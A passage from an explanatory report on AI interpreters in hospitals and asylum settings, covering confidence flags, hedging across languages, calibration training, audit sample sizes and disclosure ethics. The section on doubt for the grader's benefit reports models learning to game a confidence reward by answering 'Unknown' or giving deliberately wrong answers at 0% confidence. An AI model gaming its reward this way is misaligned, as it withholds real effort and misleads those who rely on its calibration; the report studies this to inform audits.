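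Ratings fell in all three groups of speakers, from 4.06 to 3.87 out of 5 among white Americans, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black Americans, and from 3.76 to 3.35 among native speakers of Hindi. The Hindi speakers had received the worst translations according to the bilingual scores, but their first ratings were slightly higher than the Black Americans'. They could not know that the system worked less well with their accent until somebody told them.

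The final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of questions the listener had answered correctly (0.63) than with the overall quality score (0.56), although the speakers had seen both. Like the tables in Ki and colleagues' experiment, the answers showed which facts the translation had conveyed. A clinic could do something similar by asking the patient to say in her own words when she will take the tablets. However, her answer would come back through the same interpreter, whereas Attanasio and colleagues had a bilingual person mark the answers.

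The speakers in this test read prepared text in quiet rooms, and an average of six days passed between recording a request and rating it. In Han and colleagues' test, nobody was waiting for an answer. So neither experiment shows what a doctor does when a flag appears while a patient is talking. Feinberg and colleagues note that earlier clinical studies of voice translation relied largely on text or on users' own reports of satisfaction and success. Brandenberger and colleagues staged a live conversation with an on-screen transcript, but both actors understood both languages.

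### Confident wording in several languages

A system can also express doubt in words, as in "I think she said fifteen". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examined how people respond to such phrases. The participants were 45 bilinguals for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. They saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Each participant did 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language.

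Separately, the researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer about 7,500 exam questions in each language and include a phrase expressing its confidence in each answer. They then multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident phrases by the model's error rate when it used such phrases.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
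| GPT-4o wrong when confident | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o used confident phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers, and 18% of those confident answers were wrong. Because the phrases were so common, they were little help in deciding which answers to trust. Rathi and colleagues did not measure reliance in Mandarin because the model produced too few doubtful phrases to test.

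The bottom row is a rough estimate. It combines people's reactions to geography questions with the model's errors on exam questions, and assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so the finding about human behaviour is more likely to last. GPT-4o used doubtful phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English, but bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often soften statements out of habit, and adding more hedges in such a language may do little to make listeners cautious.

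Most sentences from an interpreter carry no phrase expressing confidence or doubt. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatically confident ones. If that holds for interpreting, a listener will treat every unflagged sentence as certain, including those the system could not check.

### What gets lost between the model and the listener

A hedge works only if the model's wording matches its confidence and the listener infers that same level of confidence from the wording. Terranova and colleagues measured both.

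Asking models to hedge their answers to multiple-choice questions made their internal probabilities less reliable. The average calibration error of those probabilities was 0.11 when the models simply picked an answer, but 0.28 when they had to phrase it with a hedge. When the models answered in their own words, their hedges were somewhat better calibrated than their internal probabilities, but both were poor, with errors of 0.49 and 0.54. Translation is more like answering in one's own words than answering multiple-choice questions.

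For the second step, native speakers read 80 answers in their language and gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase seemed to express. A single phrase covered a wide range, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. The middle of the range also differed between languages, averaging about 58% in Italian and 47% in Japanese over all 80 answers. The differences were largest for the most doubtful and the most confident phrases. A flag depends on those phrases because it is meant to separate sentences that are probably wrong from the rest.

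Some of this gap may come from the phrases rather than the readers, because a language model wrote the answers separately in each language. But the researchers also removed annotators, including three of the ten for Hindi, who gave high probabilities to doubtful phrases or low ones to confident phrases, because they considered this careless. If any of them had read carefully and understood the phrases differently, the real disagreement is wider than in the reported figures.

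These differences affect how people understand the speaker's doubt as well as the interpreter's. If a witness adds "I think" out of politeness, a literal English rendering can make her sound unsure of what she saw. An AI interpreter can largely avoid the problem when expressing its own doubt by asking for an action, since "Please repeat the number" leaves less room for interpretation than "this may possibly be inaccurate".

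### Patients and applicants as recipients

In nearly all of these experiments, the person who saw the warning knew English and had no personal stake in the translation. Patients and asylum applicants do have a stake, and some of the aids would not work for those who don't know English. A mother who speaks only Somali, for example, cannot use an English back-translation of the doctor's words. Ki and colleagues note that people reading the translation would need explanations in their own language, and that back-translation would no longer be suitable.

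For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and 20 caregivers of children. The caregivers spoke 11 languages, including Pashto, Dari, Kinyarwanda and Uzbek. The interviews covered experiences and opinions and did not test any warning. One Pashto speaker had used Google Translate when their daughter had severe tooth pain, because no interpreter was available and it was "our only option". A warning would have changed little for that family unless it came with an interpreter.

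An Uzbek speaker described double-checking and triple-checking Google Translate's output, while a Mandarin speaker said it was impossible to tell whether the output was accurate. Another Pashto speaker pointed out that some people cannot read their own language and would need a spoken warning. Ficerai-Garland and colleagues used telephone interpreters for languages other than English and Spanish and analysed only the English side of those interviews, so they may have missed some of the caregivers' doubts.

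Patients may also be less inclined than doctors to question an AI interpreter's translation. *Beyond translation* reports that patients often feel reassured by AI interpreting even when it is imperfect, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. A patient may therefore not act on a flag that only she receives, particularly if she is afraid of seeming difficult. An asylum applicant has even more reason to keep quiet, because she may worry that any correction will look like a change of story.

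### Too many flags

People who receive frequent false alarms may stop responding to them, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. How often an AI interpreter would raise false alarms depends on the detector and on how many sentences are mistranslated. Suppose a consultation has 200 sentences, and the detector flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If ten sentences are wrong, it produces six correct flags and 19 false alarms, so about three flags in four are needless. If 100 are wrong, it produces 60 correct flags and ten false alarms. About six flags in seven are then correct, but the detector interrupts more than a third of the sentences and still misses 40 errors. With that many errors, a human interpreter would help the doctor more than a better detector would.

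None of these experiments ran long enough to measure fatigue. Ki and colleagues' participants typically finished in 15 minutes, and Han and colleagues' task took up to 40. In that time, people responded to highlights too readily and paid for professional translations they did not need. A doctor who sees flags all day might start the same way but later dismiss them, especially if every response means waiting for an interpreter. A supplier could find out by recording, over several months, how often staff act on a flag and how often the flagged sentence was wrong.

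### Low-resource languages

The translation experiments used Chinese, Spanish, Czech, Estonian, French and Portuguese, and the studies of hedging used languages at least as well resourced as Estonian. None tested how people respond to a flag, a back-translation or a hedge in Somali, Hausa, Dinka or any similar language. Zouhar and colleagues came closest by training one of their three Czech systems on only five million sentence pairs, to imitate a language with fewer resources. Its translations scored 4.10 overall, compared with 4.33 for the best Czech system, and users were less confident in them (3.40 against 3.70), so people did sense some of the difference. But most low-resource languages have far fewer than five million sentence pairs, and this system's translations were still good.

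Back-translation is the aid most likely to suffer in a low-resource language, because it uses the weak system twice. Suppose the system translates 70 of a doctor's 100 sentences correctly into Somali, but garbles 30% of those when translating them back into English. Even if all 30 bad translations also look wrong in English, the doctor will see 21 good ones that look just as wrong. If she rejects them all, about two in five of her rejections will be mistakes. In an emergency, she may well decide the check is useless and go back to trusting the system without it.

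## How to train a system to hedge honestly and check that it does

A system hedges honestly if it is wrong more often when it flags a sentence as uncertain than when it doesn't. Otherwise, its flags are not worth acting on. A tablet that plays "this translation may contain mistakes" before every sentence is telling the truth, but the warning doesn't help anyone tell a bad translation from a good one. Ordinary training does not teach models to hedge honestly, and some of it teaches the opposite.

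### How training creates false confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage would produce errors even if the text contained none, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Vocabulary is also partly arbitrary. The Somali word for "gallbladder" can't be worked out from the English one, and a model can still produce something that looks like Somali when the right word appeared once or never in its training text.

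Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes confidence in other languages. They tuned three open models on instructions in well-resourced languages and tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages before and after. The table shows the averages for one set of instructions.

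| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after, with smoothing | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Calibration error after, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

After tuning, accuracy rose slightly but calibration got worse, drastically in the smallest model. In Yorùbá, which the tuning data did not include, accuracy stayed the same while confidence rose. An interpreter with this problem would flag fewer Yorùbá sentences after tuning without translating them any better. But on a second test, in 29 languages, tuning lowered Mistral-7B's average calibration error from 0.150 to 0.132.

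The "smoothing" columns refer to label smoothing, a small change to the tuning. Normally, training pushes the model to give the correct option a probability of 1 and every other option 0. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 and four options, the targets become 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others, so training no longer rewards near-certainty. Huang and colleagues found that this reduced the calibration error for every model with almost no loss of accuracy. It also needed no tuning data in the low-resource languages, which makes it attractive for a language like Dinka. But smoothing may only lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which would not help a hospital pick out the wrong translations.

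Instruction tuning may also improve how a model phrases its hedges while distorting its internal probabilities, according to Terranova and colleagues. A well-phrased hedge is therefore poor evidence that the model's confidence is accurate.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model largely by test scores, and most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even if the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. BLEU and chrF++, two common translation measures, have the same flaw. They give a blank output zero, so a system tuned for a high score should always produce some translation, however doubtful.

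The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the average score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Answering gains points on average only when $q$, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold $t$. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right then gains 0.5 points on average by answering, and one that is 85% likely to be right loses 0.5. The penalty grows quickly with the stakes. If a hospital wants a dose translated only when the system is 99% sure, the penalty for a wrong dose has to be 99 times the reward for a right one.

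Teachers have long penalized wrong answers in exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

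Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, because some of the answers it withheld were right. When the question specified a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports the same pattern for the other three models. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Current models may do better, but these questions were in English, where models' confidence is usually most accurate.

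### Rewarding the true probability

Penalties teach a model when to abstain. A hospital may also want a number for each translation, so that it can set its own threshold. The Brier score rewards a model for giving its true probability of being right. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected score is

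$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is smallest when $c = q$. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average score of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence. Overstating its confidence as 99% worsens the score to 0.29, and understating it as 40% worsens the score to 0.30.

On its own, however, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a right answer:

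$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the model states its true probability, the expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting how likely that is.

They used this reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many answers, a program rewards each one, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03 on a set of questions, some of which had the necessary evidence removed. With a reward for accuracy alone, the same model reached 63.0% with an error of 0.37. The new reward also raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so ranking improved as well as calibration.

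On six other sets of questions, the model's calibration error was 0.21. This was much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained for accuracy alone, but seven times its own error on the kind of question used in training. Somali medical speech would differ from English trivia far more than any of those six sets did.

### Doubt for the grader's benefit

Putting too much weight on the Brier term can discourage the model from trying to answer correctly. If the term counts double, the expected reward becomes $q - 2q(1-q) = q(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 0.5. On any question it would probably get wrong, the model then earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns exactly 0.

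Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn this. With the double weight, a small model's accuracy on the hardest questions in one dataset fell from 21.0% to 9.6%, and on a set of difficult maths problems it fell to almost zero. On an easier maths set it barely changed. With the Brier score alone, accuracy was close to zero everywhere. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

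The model answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence because that earns points, even on some questions it could have answered correctly. The usual measures rate this as excellent calibration, since the model states 0% and is right 0% of the time. But its "Unknown" no longer separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. An AI interpreter with the same fault might flag every difficult sentence and put little effort into translating it. Auditors would catch this only if they also counted the system's good translations.

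### One model for different stakes

A hospital might want 99% certainty for a dose and accept 80% for directions to the car park. With a fixed penalty, the supplier would have to train a separate model for each target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) used the $t/(1-t)$ penalty to train one model to follow whatever target $t$ its instructions set.

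Earlier attempts had failed, and He and colleagues traced this to a routine step in the training method. The method compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward, then dividing by the spread of the rewards. If half the answers are right, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives rewards of 1 and −1, and a penalty of 9 gives 1 and −9. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after the division, so the larger penalty has no extra effect on training. He and colleagues removed the division, then scaled down the largest penalties as training went on to keep it stable.

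Their 4-billion-parameter model abstained more often when its instructions set a higher accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the target. The model was also not trained on any target above 90%, so a hospital that set one of 99% would be relying on behaviour outside the model's training.

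Models without such training also adjust to a stated threshold to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, which by default answered unless its confidence fell below about 39%. When the instructions set a threshold, the model gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have had against that threshold. A model may therefore start abstaining at a different confidence level from the one stated in its prompt.

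### Training across languages

The reinforcement learning experiments on confidence used English questions. It is uncertain whether the results would carry over to Hausa or Khmer, but there is some evidence on related kinds of training.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in eleven languages, one language per model, and tested each model on the other languages. Much of the gain in accuracy carried over, but less of it did so for lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself helped more. If confidence follows the same pattern, training in English would improve an interpreter's hedging in Swahili, but by less than in French.

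Adapting a model to a language can, it seems, make it readier to abstain in that language without making it much better at knowing when to. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models maths problems in English, French and Greek, some of them unsolvable, and told the models that this was possible. Llama-Krikri-8B, which was adapted to Greek, rejected more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than any other model, and French-Alpaca-8B did the same in French. But each also rejected more solvable problems in its own language. A supplier that reported the errors its Greek interpreter caught, but not its false alarms, would make this look like progress.

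The choice of underlying model may matter more than the training on top of it. Of the 25 models that Du and colleagues tested, the eight built on Qwen3.8 were 13.6 to 17.8 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 were 2.9 to 5.7 points less accurate. Overconfidence also rose by 5.3 points in Tamil for the Qwen3.8 models, compared with 1.5 for those built on Gemma 4. One developer had a model on each base, and accuracy fell by 15.0 points for its Qwen3.8 model and 3.0 for its Gemma 4 model. The choice of base made little difference in German, Spanish and Malay, so a buyer who tested only those languages would miss this gap.

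Du and colleagues also ran 81 training experiments. Training on English tasks improved results in Tamil, and a few thousand Tamil examples narrowed the largest losses, with little further benefit beyond 2,000. Neither more data nor retraining the whole model closed the gap. Calibration was easier to fix than accuracy, so a supplier may be able to make an interpreter's confidence estimates in Tamil more reliable before it can make the interpreter good at Tamil.

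Another approach lets a model use what it knows in one language to check its answers in another. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), the model comments on its own answer in three related languages and then decides whether to abstain. This could help where a language has a well-resourced relative, but Somali's close relatives, such as Oromo, have little data themselves. *CausalAbstain* (2025), which also uses feedback in several languages, concludes that abstaining accurately is a different problem from answering accurately. Hospitals should therefore not assume that the system that translates best is also the best at flagging its own errors.

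### Rescaling and statistical guarantees

A supplier can also correct a model's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, the supplier divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. Du and colleagues fitted a separate number for each language on 500 questions, and the calibration error fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. When they reused the English number for the other languages, confidence was 2.1 points too low. Like any rescaling, temperature scaling does not fix a poor confidence ranking.

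The hospital still has to choose a threshold, and choosing one that only just meets the error limit on a sample is unreliable. When Yao and colleagues fitted their 5% thresholds on one half of the data and applied them to the other, the error rate exceeded 5% in about half of the trials. This is to be expected, because the error rate on a new sample is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

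*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) solves this by leaving a margin for sampling error. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It then picks the loosest threshold for which this upper bound stays within the limit. If three of 100 accepted translations are wrong, the observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%, so the threshold fails a 5% limit. If 15 of 500 are wrong, the upper bound is about 4.6% and the threshold passes. Trying many thresholds on the same data requires a wider margin. When no threshold passes, the method reports that the limit is unattainable, which may be especially useful for a hospital to know about a language like Dinka.

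Conformal methods offer similar guarantees by using examples with known answers to set a cut-off that will hold, at a chosen rate, for new cases. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a conformal method to guarantee both how often a model answers and how often its answers are right. When the model answered, it was right 75% of the time, averaged over six datasets. A system with a guaranteed level of reliability can still be too unreliable for a clinic.

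All these guarantees assume that the examples used to set the threshold resemble the cases the system will handle. A threshold set on quiet recordings of one dialect carries no guarantee for another dialect on a noisy ward. Pooling languages causes a subtler problem, because the guarantee covers only the average error rate across them. A system would meet a 5% limit if 90% of its accepted translations were Spanish with a 1% error rate and 10% were Somali with a 41% error rate.

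Separate guarantees for each language avoid this. Yao and colleagues tried to certify a 5% limit language by language. They succeeded more than half the time on only two of the three systems, and only with at least 300 labelled examples per language.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. As of April 2026, OpenAI's rules ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It fits any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, so a model that answers whenever it is at least 10% sure and one that waits until it is 99% sure could both follow it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, but it also doesn't specify how uncertain a model should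 be before it abstains.

The order itself is too simple for interpreting. Silence can be dangerous when a patient has chest pain, and an interpreter can instead ask whether the speaker said fifteen or fifty, or give the translation and flag it as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, and they mention hedging and asking questions as other signals of uncertainty. A rule for AI interpreters would need to cover these and require the system to keep its own doubt separate from the speaker's. A hospital that wants this behaviour will have to write it into the contract and test for it.

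### An audit for an AI interpreter

The audit should use recordings made where the system will be used, with the speakers' consent. For a hospital, that means recording in crowded wards and over the telephone, including elderly patients and the dialects its patients speak, and testing translation in both directions. Scripted studio recordings would produce better results than the system would achieve on the ward.

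At least two native speakers of the patient's language, who also know the doctor's language well, should check each translation against the original speech. One of them needs enough medical or legal knowledge to judge which errors are serious. They should also mark cases where the system dropped the speaker's "I think" or added a hedge that sounded like the speaker's own. They should not see the system's flags, which could influence them. A third person should settle disagreements.

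The hospital can then compare the flags with the errors. Suppose 80 of 1,000 Somali utterances contain a serious error. The table shows how three systems would perform if they produced the same translations but flagged them differently.

| Flags | Utterances flagged | Serious errors missed | False alarms | Error rate without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every utterance | 1,000 | 0 | 920 | – |
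| At random | 140 | 69 | 129 | 8.0% |
| Tracking error | 140 | 32 | 92 | 3.7% |

A supplier whose system flags everything could truthfully advertise that it misses no serious errors. The random flags look selective, but the error rate among unflagged utterances is still 8%, the same as for the whole system. Only the flags that track error make unflagged utterances safer to rely on. Even those flags leave 32 serious errors unmarked, so the audit would count against using the system for Somali despite its honest hedging.

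If the system accepts a confidence target, auditors can test it on the same recordings at several targets, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for language models. Translations that pass a 90% target should be right at least 90% of the time, and the error rate should fall as the target rises.

Auditors should keep the recordings secret, or the supplier could tune the system to them. They should also compare how often the system flags utterances in the audit and in daily use. If it flags 14% of utterances in the audit but 3% on the same ward a month later, the audit's results no longer apply to the system in use.

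### How many utterances to check

The most important figure is the rate of serious errors among unflagged utterances, because people will act on those without checking. Suppose a hospital wants to show that this rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no serious error in $n$ independent utterances would be $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.07$$

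The hospital therefore needs 299 unflagged utterances with no serious errors. This number comes from the same upper bound that Dong and Shinnou use, applied to the case of zero errors. If the annotators find one serious error, the hospital needs 473 utterances in total to support the same claim, and if they find two, it needs 628. It should plan for these larger numbers in advance, because extending the audit each time an error turns up gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

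A good system can easily fail the smallest version of the test, which requires 299 clean utterances in a row. A system with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

The calculation applies to one language at a time. Ten languages need 2,990 utterances, and testing both directions separately doubles that to 5,980. A dialect that differs much from the one in the audit needs its own 299 utterances. Pooling the languages would again let good results in Spanish hide bad results in Somali. Testing more languages also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If a system had a true rate of exactly 1% in each of 20 languages, about one would still pass.

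The utterances also have to be independent, and 299 sentences from three patients are not, because an unfamiliar accent may cause a run of errors and a clear voice may cause none. It is safer to take one or two sentences from each of many conversations.

The figure of 299 is also correct only if the annotators notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, a clean result shows a true rate below 1.25%, and the hospital would need 373 clean utterances to show a rate below 1%.

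Even 1% may be too high, because it means two unflagged serious errors in a consultation of 200 sentences. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 utterances per language with no such error. Measuring what share of errors the flags catch can take even more, because the audit has to contain enough errors. If 2% of all utterances are seriously wrong, a sample of 299 will include about six errors, too few to tell a detector that catches half from one that catches most. Collecting 100 errors would take about 5,000 utterances.

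At the rate Li and colleagues paid their African-language raters, two people could check the basic test's 299 utterances for a little over $100. Raters with medical training would charge more, and the hospital may not find any who speak Khmu or Dinka. It would also have to pay for the test again each time the supplier changes the model.

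## The arguments for and against disclosure

An audit can show that a system's flags track its errors. Somebody still has to decide whether to switch the flags on and who should receive them. The case for disclosure rests on four premises:

1. The listener cannot detect the error.
2. The system has some information about it.
3. Telling the listener leads to better decisions.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

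How plausible each one is depends on whether the disclosure is a use notice, a general warning or an utterance flag.

### Can the listener detect the error?

In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) gives the example of a patient who uses an idiom for tightness in the chest. The system translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the doctor decides that further tests can wait. Patients often complain of discomfort, so the doctor has no reason to question the word.

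The person who needs the interpreter may be no better able to judge its accuracy. Durdiyeva (2026), in *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice*, studied 271 decisions of the British tribunal that hears second-stage immigration and asylum appeals. In one case, a judge had relied on a man's statement that he was happy with his interpreter, despite accepting that the man was illiterate and spoke no English. The appeal judge called this an error because the man could hardly have known whether the English version of his answers was accurate. His interpreter was human, but he would have had the same problem with an AI interpreter.

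A use notice serves a different purpose, which is to let people know that a machine is translating at all. This is usually obvious when there is a tablet on the desk, but often isn't with a document. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a British asylum appeal in which a witness's letter ended with an offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format". The judge suspected that a chatbot had written this line. The witness, who had first said that his daughter translated the letter, then explained that ChatGPT had translated it from Arabic and his daughter had checked the result. The solicitors who filed the letter had not noticed.

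People who know that a machine is translating may still not know what can go wrong. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that users understand neither how machine translation fails nor the risks of translation in general. A general warning can therefore give them new information, provided that it describes the likely errors rather than just mentioning that errors are possible.

### Is there anything to disclose?

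Notices that an AI interpreter is in use and general warnings about its errors don't require a confidence signal, so hospital staff who have read the Seattle results can already warn Somali families. The feasibility of disclosure is in serious doubt only for flags on individual utterances, which depend on that signal.

Lopez Vera writes that translation models are not designed to detect when they are likely to fail, and calls the result a "confidence illusion". That seems a fair description of many products, but it understates what is possible, since detectors trained on labelled answers still did clearly better than chance in Urdu. The evidence is less encouraging for languages with less data. In Grimbly's test, models could answer only 7.6% of questions in African languages without exceeding their English error rate.

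Models may also give firm answers where people hesitate. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports a test in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, in which eight linguists and an AI judge rated chatbots' answers to refugees' questions. The linguists often chose "unsure" when asked whether an answer was fair, but the AI judge never did in 655 evaluations. This is only indirect evidence about interpreters, because the AI judge was rating chatbots' answers rather than the accuracy of its own translations.

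### Does telling people help?

A warning helps only if people can act on it. After a use notice or a general warning, a patient can ask for a human interpreter, but if there isn't one she will probably use the machine anyway. An utterance flag leaves more options, because the doctor can ask again, use simpler words or point to a picture. The user studies suggest that the doctor will respond better if she can also see what the problem might be, though none of the studies covered a low-resource language.

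Even a doctor who can't resolve the uncertainty can sometimes choose an action that is safe either way. If the interpretation leaves it unclear whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor can prescribe a different antibiotic. To do that, she needs to see both possible meanings, not just a red mark beside the sentence.

The timing of disclosure matters too. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) argues that system design should help people assess risks independently and in time. A correction added to the file the next day does little for a patient who has already gone home with the wrong instructions.

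### When a flag is worth the interruption

Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and whether the flag would prevent that harm. A system should flag an utterance when

$$p \times a \times H > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the utterance contains a serious error, $a$ is the chance that the flag averts the harm, $H$ is the harm and $C$ is the cost of interrupting. Dividing both sides by $aH$ gives the threshold:

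$$p > \frac{C}{aH}$$

If the harm is as bad as 200 interruptions and the flag prevents it 60% of the time, the threshold is 1 / (0.6 × 200), or 0.83%. The system should therefore interrupt for an utterance with a 1% chance of containing a serious error. The table shows how the threshold changes with other illustrative figures.

| Possible error | Harm, in interruptions | Chance that the flag averts it | Flag if the chance of error exceeds |
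|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for a follow-up appointment | 200 | 60% | 0.83% |
| The same, once staff mostly ignore flags | 200 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Wrong directions to the car park | 5 | 60% | 33% |
| Life-threatening dose | 20,000 | 60% | 0.008% |

If an interruption takes ten seconds, 200 of them take about 33 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a missed appointment, but far too little for preventing an overdose. If preventing an overdose justifies 20,000 interruptions, the threshold is so low that a hospital would need about 36,000 utterances without a serious error to show that unflagged output met it. For content this dangerous, it makes more sense to confirm every utterance, whatever the system's confidence.

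The rule also depends on a good estimate of $p$, which is hardest to get in low-resource languages. Without one for each sentence, the hospital has to use the average error rate for the language, so its flags amount to a general warning.

### When most passages are wrong

Suppose that a system seriously mistranslates 120 of the 200 sentences in a consultation, which is plausible given the Seattle results in Somali. If each error does as much harm as 200 interruptions, the rule requires the system to flag every sentence. Even if the flags averted 60% of the harm, 48 serious errors would remain. They would do as much harm as 9,600 interruptions, and the flags would add another 200. The 60% figure is optimistic, because asking again only produces another translation from the same system.

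A human interpreter who made four serious errors in the same consultation would do as much harm as 800 interruptions. The machine would be the better choice only if waiting for the interpreter did more harm than 9,000 interruptions, which at ten seconds each would take 25 hours.

The rule doesn't cover this because it only compares flagging a sentence with leaving it unflagged. The hospital has to decide beforehand whether the system is good enough to use for the language. If it makes errors in most passages, the hospital should withdraw it or have a bilingual person supervise every exchange. Line-by-line flags would slow the conversation down and still leave the doctor without a reliable account of what the patient said.

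### The argument from consent

A patient may have a right to know that AI is being used even if knowing would not change what she does. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises an argument by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues based on informed consent law, which requires clinicians to disclose what would be material to a reasonable patient's decision. In recent American surveys, many people said that AI would affect how they felt about their care, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified of its use.

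People also seem to value disclosure for its own sake. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family councils at an American hospital network. Respondents agreed that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (4.48 out of 5) but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). Twenty of the 21 were white and 17 had a degree, so this is weak evidence of what a Khmu-speaking patient would want.

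Some clinicians think such notices go too far. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* describes focus groups in which physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own paperwork, and a bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should also need permission for each type of suture. The comparison works for much hospital software, but not for an interpreter, which changes what the patient hears about her operation. If the interpreter garbles the risks, her consent is itself in doubt.

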